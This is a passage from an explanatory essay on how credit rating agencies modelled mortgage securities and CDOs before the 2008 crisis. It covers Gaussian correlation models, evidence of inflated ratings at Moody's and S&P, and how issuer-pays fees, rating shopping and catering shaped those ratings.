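For a large pool, the usual tool was the one-factor Gaussian model. It gives each borrower a score for financial strength, made up partly of the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and partly of the borrower's own luck. Both parts follow a normal distribution. A borrower whose score falls below a threshold defaults, and the threshold is set so that this happens with the right average frequency. In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, and the share of borrowers who default depends only on the economy:

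p(Z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Z) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

- p is the average chance that a borrower defaults.
- Z is the state of the economy, where 0 is normal and negative values are bad.
- ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.
- Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation, so Φ⁻¹(5%) is −1.645.
- p(Z) is the share of borrowers who default when the economy is in state Z.

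Bank regulators use the same formula to decide how much capital banks need. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) traces the formula to work by Robert Merton and Oldrich Vasicek. It applies the formula to an economy so bad that the chance of a worse one is only one in a thousand, which corresponds to a Z of −3.09.

Suppose that p is 5% and ρ is 0.05. In the one-in-a-thousand economy, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.224 × 3.09) ÷ 0.975, or about −0.98. Φ(−0.98) is about 16%, so about 16% of the loans default. If lenders recover 40% of each defaulted loan, the pool loses 60% of 16%, or about 10%. A senior tranche that loses money only after the pool has lost 10% would narrowly avoid a loss. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

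| Average chance of default (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Defaults in the bad economy | Loss to the pool | Share of the pool that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 3% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 16% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 38% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 54% | 33% | 67% |

A fall in house prices could double p, as in the last row, because struggling borrowers could no longer sell their houses for enough to repay their loans. It would also reduce what lenders recover. If recovery dropped from 40% to 30%, the share that escapes would fall from 67% to 62%.

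An issuer who relied on the second row would sell 90% of the pool as a senior tranche with a 0.1% chance of loss. That chance would be about 4% if ρ were really 0.20, and about 18% if p were also 10%.

The ρ in this formula is usually much larger than the default correlation in the two-bond example, which is a different measure. In *CDO rating methodology* (Fender and Kiff, 2004), a ρ of 0.30 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.08 for bonds with a 2.81% chance of default. Published correlation figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

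### How Moody's rated mortgage pools

Moody's used a different method for mortgages. From about 1996 to late 2006, its method for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records, began with data on past defaults and losses. Its sources included mortgage insurers, the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and pools that Moody's had already rated. Moody's used this data to link losses to features of the loans, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. In one of its examples, raising the average loan by 10% of the house's value increased the pool's expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. Moody's then adjusted the estimate based on its opinion of the lender.

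A senior tranche's risk depends on unusually large losses, so Moody's also needed to know how much the pool's loss might differ from the average. It assumed that losses followed a lognormal distribution, in which very large losses are possible but rare, and it used a smaller standard deviation for pools with many loans spread across the country. Like ρ in the Gaussian model, the standard deviation accounted for borrowers defaulting together, which makes a pool's losses vary more.

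The next step was to calculate how much of each possible loss would reach each tranche. Suppose a pool has a 90% chance of losing 2%, a 9% chance of losing 6% and a 1% chance of losing 12%. Other investors absorb losses up to 10% of the pool, and a senior tranche covers the remaining 90%. Only the 12% loss reaches the senior tranche, which then loses 2 ÷ 90, or 2.2% of its value. Its expected loss is 1% × 2.2%, or 0.022%. Moody's five-year benchmarks are 0.0171% for Aa1, the second-highest grade, and 0.0374% for Aa2, the third-highest. The tranche therefore meets the benchmark for Aa2 but not for Aa1.

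S&P measured the probability of default, so it would have scored the same tranche at 1%, however little the tranche lost. According to Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, S&P required a default probability of at most 0.36% over ten years for a top grade, while Moody's required an expected loss of at most 0.0055% over the same period.

In 2003 Moody's introduced a more detailed model for mortgages to stronger borrowers, based on more than 500,000 loans. It simulated each loan in a pool under 1,250 scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. Loans in the same state faced the same house prices, so their defaults were correlated without anyone having to choose a value for ρ. But the results depended on the scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. Moody's began using a subprime version only in late 2006.

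By then, house prices were already falling. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a subsidiary that did not rate securities, forecast that national house prices would probably decline in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. By early 2009 they had fallen 31% from their peak.

The historical data were also a poor guide to the newer loans. Coval and his co-authors report that subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while borrowers' average credit quality declined. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate investigation, found that from 2004 to 2007 Moody's and S&P used models whose data were inadequate to predict how high-risk mortgages would perform. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, wrote in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that the agencies had failed to assess the risks of new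 mortgage products adequately.

### How the agencies rated CDOs

Issuers found the lower tranches of mortgage securities hard to sell, so they put many of them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds or loans that are themselves divided into tranches. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets, and gave its top grade to 84% of them by value.

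To rate a CDO, Moody's needed a default probability, a recovery rate and a correlation for the securities in the pool. It derived the default probability from each security's existing rating. If it had rated a mortgage security too highly, the error carried over into the rating of every CDO that held it.

Moody's older method accounted for correlation by replacing the real pool with an imaginary one containing fewer loans, which were assumed to default independently. The number of loans in the imaginary pool was the diversity score. For example, Fender and Kiff calculate that 60 equal loans, spread evenly over ten industries, have a diversity score of 30. If each loan has a 2.81% chance of default, the chance that more than a tenth of the pool defaults is about 0.1% with 60 independent loans and 0.9% with 30. Using fewer loans therefore makes large losses more likely, as correlation does.

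By the mid-2000s, all three agencies also had software that simulated defaults with versions of the Gaussian model. Fender and Kiff compared the agencies' correlation assumptions for company debt by applying them to the same 60 loans, worth $600 million in total. The table shows the expected loss on a senior tranche when other investors absorb the first $25 million of losses.

| Method | ρ within an industry | ρ between industries | Senior tranche's expected loss |
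|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 0.30 | 0 | 0.053% |
| Moody's simulation | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.057% |
| Moody's diversity score | 0.55 (implied) | 0 | 0.093% |
| Fitch (approximate) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.288% |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest for identical loans. The agencies would have given different ratings, because the comparison leaves out other parts of their methods, such as the safety margin Moody's added to its diversity-score results. But correlation alone could change a grade substantially. When other investors absorbed the first $50 million of losses, raising ρ between industries from 0 to 0.20 lowered the senior tranche's rating from AAA to BBB+.

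The agencies chose these correlations using historical data and judgement, and could change them. By 2005, S&P assumed a correlation of 0.15 between US companies in the same industry and 0.05 between those in different industries, according to Wojtowicz.

Issuers could do the calculations too, because S&P published its assumptions and offered software that applied them. An issuer who wanted the largest possible AAA tranche could find the loss that the pool had a 0.36% chance of exceeding, and have the tranche absorb only losses beyond that point. In Wojtowicz's example, a pool of 100 bonds rated BBB−, that loss was 19.45%. A tranche sized this way only just met the AAA standard, so it had no spare protection if an input was too optimistic.

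A committee set the final rating and could depart from the model's result. The method therefore left room for judgement at several points, which agencies could have used to please issuers. But even inputs chosen in good faith could produce badly wrong ratings for CDOs.

### Why CDOs multiplied errors

A typical mortgage security, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff describe it, was 80% AAA, 15% AA or A, 3% BBB and 2% lower grades. The BBB tranche lost nothing until the pool had lost 2%, and lost everything once the pool had lost 5%. In between,

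share of the BBB tranche lost = (pool loss − 2%) ÷ 3%

Suppose a CDO buys the BBB tranches of many such pools. In the staff's example, 76% of the CDO is rated AAA, and the lower tranches, which make up the other 24%, absorb losses first. The table shows what happens if every mortgage pool loses the same amount.

| Loss on each mortgage pool | Loss on the mortgage securities' AAA tranches | Loss on their BBB tranches | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranche |
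|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | None |
| 3% | None | 33% | 12% |
| 4% | None | 67% | 56% |
| 5% | None | 100% | 100% |

The CDO's AAA tranche goes from losing nothing to losing everything when mortgage losses rise by an extra three percentage points. The mortgage securities' own AAA tranches would lose money only after the pools had lost 20%. If lenders recover 40% of each defaulted loan, the CDO's AAA tranche starts to lose money when about 4.5% of the mortgages default, while the mortgage securities' AAA tranches lose nothing until a third of the mortgages default.

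The CDO's AAA tranche was therefore safe only if the mortgage pools did badly at different times. Securities firms argued that they would, and the rating agencies agreed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission writes in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, that the agencies believed that if one security went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

That belief was much more reasonable for individual borrowers than for whole pools. One borrower's divorce or illness has little to do with another's, so such misfortunes average out in a pool of thousands of mortgages. The pool's losses then depend mostly on conditions that affect other pools too, such as national house prices and interest rates. In the one-factor model, very large pools with the same p and ρ lose the same amount, as in the table. A CDO could still gain some protection from differences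 between the pools, such as where the houses were or when the lenders had made the loans.

Many CDOs had little of this protection. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70% of the securities in them were backed by mortgages or home equity loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About 75% of the collateral came from mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Many issuers also used the same models to build very similar CDOs, so a single mistake affected many CDOs.

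Coval and colleagues showed that CDOs could multiply errors even if the pools were independent. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%. They then combined the 40 middle tranches in a CDO and divided it into tranches at the same points. The table shows how the ratings change if the bonds are riskier than the 5% estimate.

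| Tranche | 5% (the estimate) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tranche of an original pool | BBB− | B range | CCC | CC |
| Middle tranche of the CDO | AAA | BBB range | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | B range |

If the bonds' default probability rises from 5% to 7.5%, they stay in the BB range, but the CDO's middle tranche falls from AAA to the edge of investment grade or close to it. At 10%, that tranche loses half of its expected payoff, while the original middle tranches lose 8% of theirs. The CDO's senior tranche is still rated AAA at 10% but collapses at higher probabilities, so a stable rating did not mean that the tranche had much protection left.

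The securities issued in 2006 followed this pattern. Just under 10% of the mortgage-backed securities that Moody's had rated Aaa eventually failed to repay some of their principal. More than 80% of the Aaa tranches of CDOs built from such securities did the same.

Better inputs would have prevented many of these errors, but a rating also leaves out when losses are likely to occur. A single company can fail in a good year, whereas a well-diversified pool suffers large losses mainly in a recession, when investors can least afford them. Investors should therefore demand a higher yield from a CDO tranche than from a corporate bond with the same chance of default. Wojtowicz estimated the fair extra yield over a risk-free investment for three securities that S&P's method would all rate BBB−. It was 1.1 percentage points a year for a corporate bond, 3.2 for a CDO tranche and 7.5 for a tranche of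 a CDO made from other CDOs' tranches. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but an investor who demanded the same yield on all three because they had the same rating would have accepted far too little on the two CDO tranches.

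## Did rating agencies bend their assumptions to give higher ratings?

Rating agencies did bend their assumptions in several documented cases. S&P's raters used more lenient assumptions than the colleagues who monitored the same deals, S&P slowed the release of a new model after a bank objected, and Moody's gave its top grade under a looser standard than the one it published. The agencies also made mistakes about house prices that many others shared, and these could have ruined most CDOs built from mortgage securities even if the agencies hadn't bent their assumptions.

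### Larger AAA tranches than the model supported

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using records from one of the three big agencies. The records include the inputs and results of the agency's model, so Griffin and Tang could compare each result with the rating investors saw. The model supports an AAA rating for, at most, the part of the pool that escapes losses in its AAA scenario, which is about as unlikely as the default of an AAA bond.

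To check whether the agency's model was unusual, Griffin and Tang built a simple version of the Gaussian model. They used the agency's figures for each pool's average credit quality, maturity and correlation, and assumed that investors recover 40% after a default. For one pool of 210 loans, 10,000 simulated outcomes gave an AAA-scenario loss of 46.5%, which leaves an AAA tranche of 53.5%. Over the whole sample, an average of 58% of each pool could be rated AAA under the simple model and 63% under the agency's model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82. The agency's calculations were therefore fairly standard, although any error in the inputs would affect both models.

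The final ratings were much further from the agency's model. On average, the agency rated 75.5% of a CDO AAA, while its model supported 63.4%, a gap of 12.1 percentage points according to Griffin and Tang's 2009 working paper. The published abstract gives no average but states that the adjustments grew over time.

The agency made its largest adjustments to CDOs for which the model supported the least AAA. In the fifth with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, the model supported about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing. Very different pools therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

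A rating committee can have good reasons to depart from a model, and the agencies listed several, such as an experienced manager, insurance on the senior tranches or a reserve line of credit. Griffin and Tang found that these features explained almost none of the adjustments. For 408 of the CDOs, they also had results from a separate cash-flow test, which estimates how many defaults a tranche can survive. CDOs with a wider margin in that test should have received larger adjustments, but they received smaller ones.

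Larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades by July 2009. An adjustment 10 points larger was associated with 21% to 38% higher odds of a worse downgrade, depending on which other characteristics the calculation takes into account. If the committees had known something reassuring that the model left out, the tranches they enlarged should have held up at least as well as the others.

The table shows the results by type of CDO.

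| What the CDO held | AAA share the model supported | AAA share issued | Adjustment | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Corporate loans | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

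CDOs of mortgage securities received the smallest adjustments and had the most downgrades. The agency was generous to every type of CDO, so generosity alone can't explain why those CDOs did so much worse.

### AAA ratings by an AA standard

Griffin and Tang found that 91.2% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's published standard for AA. The model results already included this looser standard, so it enlarged the average AAA tranche by about 2.7 points beyond what the adjustments added.

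Around 1 April 2007, the agency began to hold new CDOs to the published AAA standard but kept judging older CDOs by a looser one. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. They also found 27 CDOs with identical model results for all 19 rating grades, which is nearly impossible for pools that differ as much as these did.

Moody's has acknowledged doing something similar. According to the Justice Department, which announced a settlement with Moody's in January 2017, the agency began using a more lenient standard for some Aaa CDO tranches in 2004 and extended it to all of them in 2005. In 2006 it authorised that standard or an even looser one for all Aaa structured securities. Many issuers and the banks that arranged their deals knew about this, but Moody's published nothing about it for the general market, so sellers often knew more than buyers about what Aaa meant.

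Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB and would have been worth 20.1% less, or $86 billion less for the whole sample. This estimate applies to the tranches as the banks sized them. The same pools could still have supported smaller tranches that deserved a AAA rating.

### Two teams with one model

One team at a rating agency rates a CDO when the bank sells it, and another team monitors it afterward. The raters deal with the bank and help bring in business, while the monitors have much less contact with clients. A companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), compared what the two teams at one agency entered into the same model. It did not name the agency, but *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020) identifies it as S&P. The companion study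 shares data with the larger one, so the larger one probably describes S&P too.

The comparison covers 355 CDOs on which the monitors first reported within 180 days of the rating. The monitors' estimate of correlation was 14.9% higher on average. They thought the securities in the pool were at least one notch worse than the raters had assumed in 36.8% of the CDOs, and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. (A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A−.)

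The average effect on ratings was small. The monitors' assumptions raised the pool loss in the AAA scenario from 32.5% to about 34%, and Griffin and Tang calculate in an earlier draft that the AAA share would have fallen only from 67.5% to 66.0%. But many banks had sized their AAA tranches to only just pass the agency's main test for that grade. With the monitors' figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the test. The agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the monitors' first report, and Griffin and Tang conclude that it seems to have ignored the warning.

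Two innocent explanations can account for at most part of the disagreement between the teams. The first is that raters often had to work from an incomplete pool, and the CDO's manager might then have bought worse securities than planned. But the gap also appeared when the pool was complete or nearly complete at the time of the rating. A longer wait between the two reports went with a larger fall in the pool's estimated quality, but not with a larger rise in correlation. The second explanation is the mortgage market's decline in 2007, but the teams already disagreed before then. The gap in correlation was close to zero in the early years and widened from 2005 to 2007.

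The monitors' higher correlation estimates helped predict which AAA tranches the agency would later downgrade, though the average gap raised the odds of a worse downgrade by only about 9%. Their lower opinion of the securities in the pool did not help predict downgrades. The study is therefore better evidence that raters were biased in one direction than that the bias caused large losses.

### Ratings of the mortgage pools

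CDO ratings depended on the ratings of the mortgage securities inside them. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery examined those ratings in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010). According to Griffin's summary of the study, the ratings became more inflated over time, particularly from 2005 to 2007. A simple model using loan characteristics and historical data that the agencies had predicted defaults and later rating changes better than the ratings did.

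Lenders and banks also gave the agencies false information. Griffin cites his work with Gonzalo Maturana, which found that 48.8% of the loans behind privately issued mortgage securities had an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second loan on the house or a false claim that the owner would live there. The agencies can fairly blame this deception for some of their error, but not all of it, because the simple model did better with information available to them at the time.

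Ashcraft and his co-authors' result doesn't show whether the agencies inflated ratings deliberately. An agency that kept its old assumptions while lenders made riskier loans would also have produced increasingly inflated ratings.

Moody's seems to have neglected its methods in this way. According to the Justice Department, Moody's told investors that its ratings mainly addressed expected loss, but from 2001 its mortgage group used an internal tool that did not calculate expected loss for tranches below Aaa. The tool instead imitated ratings from an older model. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check suggested "our ratings are 4 notches off".

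The SEC examined all three agencies in 2008 and found that none had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, according to Investment Executive's *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies disclosure to investors*. That makes it harder to tell a biased decision from a careless one, because nobody can compare what a committee did with what it should have done.

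### House prices

The agencies' best defence concerns house prices. National prices had not fallen since the Great Depression, so a model built on data from recent decades had no example of a national decline. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening.

That defence is much weaker for the period from late 2006. S&P agreed to an account of those months in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2015). In November 2006 the head of the team that monitored mortgage securities sent colleagues a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble", which covered the subprime deals S&P had rated that year. In more than half of them, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the protection for the lowest-rated tranche. Minutes of the team's meeting on 11 January 2007 record that a "Housing Bubble" existed and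 was deflating, and that securities rated A and below were in trouble in 80% of deals.

On 7 February the monitors recommended warning the public that lower tranches from about 30 deals might be downgraded. Five days later, a committee that included staff who rated new deals issued the warning for 18 tranches from 11 deals. The head of the monitoring team wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives kept her from downgrading more because they feared losing business.

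S&P announced on 10 July that it might downgrade 612 classes of subprime mortgage securities. Between the February meeting and that announcement, it kept rating CDOs backed by such securities without adjusting for the downgrades its own analysts expected. An honest failure to foresee the fall in house prices can't explain those ratings.

The US Senate's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reaches a similar conclusion about both large agencies. Their analysts knew that house prices were unsustainable, lending standards were loosening and fraud was increasing, but for years neither agency acted on the warnings. An analyst's warning is weaker evidence than a company's forecast, since some employees at any large firm will be pessimistic. But the warnings from S&P's monitoring staff carry more weight because those employees were responsible for these securities and were looking at missed payments.

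### Correlation

Griffin cites his 2017 study with Jordan Nickerson, which concluded that the agencies assumed lower default correlations between the securities in CDOs than reasonable methods would have produced from pre-crisis data. The study found that Moody's and S&P assumed correlations of only 0.01 to 0.02. In the earlier example of two bonds, a correlation of 0.01 would raise the chance that both default only from 1% to 1.09%.

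Moody's developed and tested a new method to deal with the problem. One of its analysts wrote, "As the correlations increase our Aaa will be even harder to achieve." The analyst may have been honestly worried about the method, but the comment also shows that staff knew which result would hurt business.

S&P's records are more explicit about motive. In 2004 the company was updating CDO Evaluator, the software it used to rate CDOs. The head of its CDO group wanted the update to have little effect on deals backed by lower-grade debt, where S&P would lose business if the model became tougher. For deals backed by investment-grade debt, he wanted ratings to improve by two or three notches so that S&P could gain market share. He expected a senior analyst's proposed changes to hurt the business, so he resisted them.

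S&P planned to release the new version after 11 July 2005 and showed it to several investment banks first. One bank replied that S&P's existing model gave the best ratings of the three agencies for some pools of lower-rated debt, and that S&P would lose this advantage with the new version. On 20 July the manager then in charge of the group reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release. The *Statement of Facts* doesn't say how much the ratings of particular deals would have changed, so nobody can use it to calculate what the delay cost investors.

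Staff also discussed market share in emails. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's list of exhibits includes an internal S&P message from August 2006 that reads, "How many times have I accommodated you on tight deals?" In another, from June 2006, S&P staff said they expected to lose business because Moody's would give higher ratings to secured loans. Griffin quotes an October 2007 email in which Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the board that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality".

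Emails like these are easy to overrate. The SEC reviewed more than two million emails, and in the most famous one an analyst complained that S&P would rate a deal even if it were "structured by cows". S&P told Congress that the same examination had found no evidence that it compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought in 2009 that this was broadly right, because the evidence of mishandling was then mostly a few embarrassing messages. The facts that S&P accepted in 2015 are stronger evidence because they connect the concern about market share to particular decisions.

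### Downgrades and settlements

Mass downgrades began with S&P's announcement in July 2007. In Griffin and Tang's sample, 36.9% of the CDO debt originally rated AAA, by value, still had that rating in July 2009, and 31.2% had fallen to CC, a grade just above default. By comparison, about 88% of AAA corporate ratings stay AAA in a typical year.

Senate investigators said the sudden downgrades were, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011). Many contracts required a firm to hand over cash or collateral if an agency cut its rating. For example, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report that MBIA, which insured bonds, became liable under such terms for $4.5 billion of collateral and another $2.9 billion to settle terminated contracts. Before the downgrades, inflated ratings had also let banks hold less capital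 against mortgage securities.

S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion, half of it a federal penalty, to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay nearly $864 million, including a federal penalty of $437.5 million. Neither settlement proves fraud. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, and Moody's (2017) stressed that its agreement contained "no finding of any violation of law". But both agencies accepted statements of fact, which are more reliable than the allegations in a lawsuit.

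### How much was honest error?

The agencies may have simply made mistakes. In this explanation, they extrapolated from a benign period, lenders were making kinds of loans with almost no history, and much of the information about those loans was false. If everyone had made the same mistakes, we wouldn't need the fees to explain the agencies' errors.

Some research supports this explanation. In *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang (also Griffin's co-author) and Wang (2009) attribute part of the mispricing of CDOs to badly specified models and short data histories. They simulated defaults with a model that Duffie and colleagues published in 2008, which the agencies could hardly have been expected to use in 2005. A later version, *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing*, found that more advanced assumptions about correlation could have reduced the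 amount of debt that qualified as AAA under the models.

Investors with their own money at risk made similar mistakes. Benmelech and Dlugosz list about $520 billion of write-downs, including $209 billion at North American banks, some of which had helped create the securities. Bankers who knew the ratings were worthless would presumably have kept fewer of these securities. They may have been negligent, or happy to hold anything that required little capital, but their losses make it harder to believe that everyone in the business knew the ratings were worthless. Griffin replies that ordinary AAA investors never saw the loan-level checks the banks had, and that some banks were also betting against the lower tranches.

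Griffin has a stake in how this evidence is read. He discloses that he and his consulting firm worked for the Justice Department and some states on the S&P and Moody's cases for more than six years, and that another of his firms is a party to lawsuits against banks. These ties matter more for his conclusions about fraud than for the size of the adjustments, because the main figures in his studies with Tang come from an agency's own records.

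Honest error can explain why a model was wrong about house prices, but not why a committee overrode the model most where it supported the least AAA-rated debt, why Moody's did not publish its looser standard, or why S&P slowed an update after hearing that the update would lose it business. It also doesn't explain why S&P rated CDOs in the spring of 2007 while its monitors expected mass downgrades.

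These decisions probably made a modest difference to the mortgage CDOs that failed worst. In the earlier example of a CDO made from BBB tranches, a 3% loss on each mortgage pool costs the CDO a third of its value. An AAA tranche covering 79.8% of the CDO, the average for mortgage CDOs in Griffin and Tang's sample, would then lose 16%, while one covering the 71.7% that the model supported would lose 7%. But if each pool loses 5%, both AAA tranches lose everything. Real CDOs also held some better-rated securities, but the size of the AAA tranche still hardly matters at losses that severe.

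A higher correlation assumption would have mattered more, because it could have stopped agencies from giving the top grade to most of a pool of BBB tranches. Error and self-interest are also hardest to separate for this assumption. The low figure came partly from limited data and a crude model, but it also brought in business, and at least one Moody's analyst could see how a higher figure would affect the Aaa ratings.

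## Does it matter who pays for a credit rating?

Who pays matters, but it only partly explains inflated ratings. S&P's ratings rose when it began to charge issuers instead of investors, and agencies are slower to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client money. But issuers also paid for the ratings of ordinary company bonds, which held up far better than those of mortgage securities. How much an agency inflates its ratings also depends on what it can earn from one generous rating and how likely investors are to notice.

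### When inflating a rating pays

An agency that cares only about money will inflate a rating if

extra fee now > chance of exposure × future business lost

Suppose the extra fee is 1 and the chance of exposure is 10%. If exposure would cost the agency future business worth 8, the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the fee, so it won't deter the agency. If the future business is worth 12, the expected loss is 1.2, and the agency does better by being honest.

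*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; final version 2012) models competing agencies that choose whether to rate honestly. In the model, the issuer sees the proposed rating before paying and refuses to buy a bad one, so the agency earns nothing from an honest bad rating. Investors catch an agency that lied only if the investment defaults. If an agency's bad assessments are right 80% of the time, and bad investments default 12.5% of the time, the chance that a lie is exposed is 80% × 12.5%, or 10%.

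Booms weaken the restraint in two ways. Fewer bad investments default, so an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed. More investors also take ratings at face value, so a good rating is worth more to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it. The table shows how much future business an agency must have at stake for honest ratings to be more profitable than inflated ones.

| Conditions | Extra fee | Chance of exposure | Future business needed to deter |
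|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Boom, with fewer defaults | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Boom, with fewer defaults and more trusting investors | 2 | 5% | 40 |

Agencies are also more tempted to inflate ratings when one client brings them a lot of business. Bolton and his co-authors cite an SEC sample in which 12 banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage securities and 11 banks arranged 92% of the CDOs built from them. An agency that offended one of those banks could lose a large part of its income from these products. An agency that offended a company issuing bonds would usually lose one client among hundreds.

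The model probably overstates how well reputation keeps agencies honest, because it assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, which real investors usually can't do. Even with S&P's internal records, it is hard to separate dishonesty from error in the ratings of 2005 to 2007.

### Shopping among honest agencies

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes the most favourable. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this is enough to bias published ratings. For the same reason, a company that hires the most optimistic of several honest banks usually gets too high an estimate.

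The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating is too high, on average, by the following number of notches on the rating scale.

| Agencies asked | Typical error of a quarter of a notch | Typical error of one notch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.21 | 0.85 |

This could explain why the problem became serious only in the 2000s, although issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. Agencies tend to agree about simple bonds, so an issuer gains little by shopping around for a rating. They disagree more about complex securities, which issuers began to sell in much greater numbers.

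Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many agencies an issuer had approached. But before 2010, an issuer in the United States could pay a small fee to cancel the contract and keep an unwanted rating secret. Shopping can't explain an error that all the agencies share. If every agency underestimates the risk of falling house prices, even the lowest rating will be too high.

### Shopping or catering?

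Agencies may also respond to shopping with rating catering, which means relaxing their own standards to match a more lenient competitor. Suppose S&P's method allows 70% of a pool to be rated AAA and Moody's allows 75%. If both agencies stick to their methods, a bank that wants 75% will publish only Moody's rating. If S&P caters, it will accept 75% too, and the bank can publish both.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested these explanations with 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. If agencies were honest, a tranche with two AAA ratings should have been safer than a tranche with one, because it had passed two independent tests. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on CDOs that both Moody's and S&P had rated. On a typical deal, that was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times the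 usual fee for a rating.

But the CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies did better. Their odds of an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment, were 63% lower than those of CDOs with two ratings, after allowing for the type of CDO, its year and the yield investors demanded. The difference came mainly from CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007. Among CDOs issued earlier, those with two ratings did about as well as the others or slightly better.

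This result is evidence against pure shopping, but it is weaker evidence for catering. Only 11.1% of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the study couldn't measure. Banks might also have sought a second rating for their weakest deals, to reassure investors. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite pattern in an earlier study, but they examined the securities inside CDOs, and their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

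The agencies' own calculations give better evidence of catering. Griffin and his co-authors had both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default correlation for the same pool differed by 57% on average, and their estimates of default probability by 30%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through one model, the share of the pool that qualified as AAA differed by six percentage points on average. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value were rated AAA by both.

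Moody's and S&P reached the same grade by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure by about seven points more than it otherwise would have. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche by 10 points, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5. Agencies working independently would have had no reason to move towards each other.

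Favorable information that only one agency's model included could also have brought the two agencies' ratings closer together. But as in Griffin and Tang's earlier study, larger adjustments predicted more downgrades, this time at both agencies.

Catering also requires the stricter agency to know what its rival will accept, and the banks could provide that information. Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that underwriters were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency". Another former manager, Eric Kolchinsky, said he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The bank then shopped for ratings, taking the deal to another agency and still getting the two AAA ratings it wanted. A manager who had seen this happen would have known that the next refusal could also lose the agency a deal.

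### When S&P changed who paid

The best test of whether it matters who pays would change the payer and keep everything else the same. Something close to this happened in July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers instead of investors. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so its ratings of the same bonds provide a benchmark.

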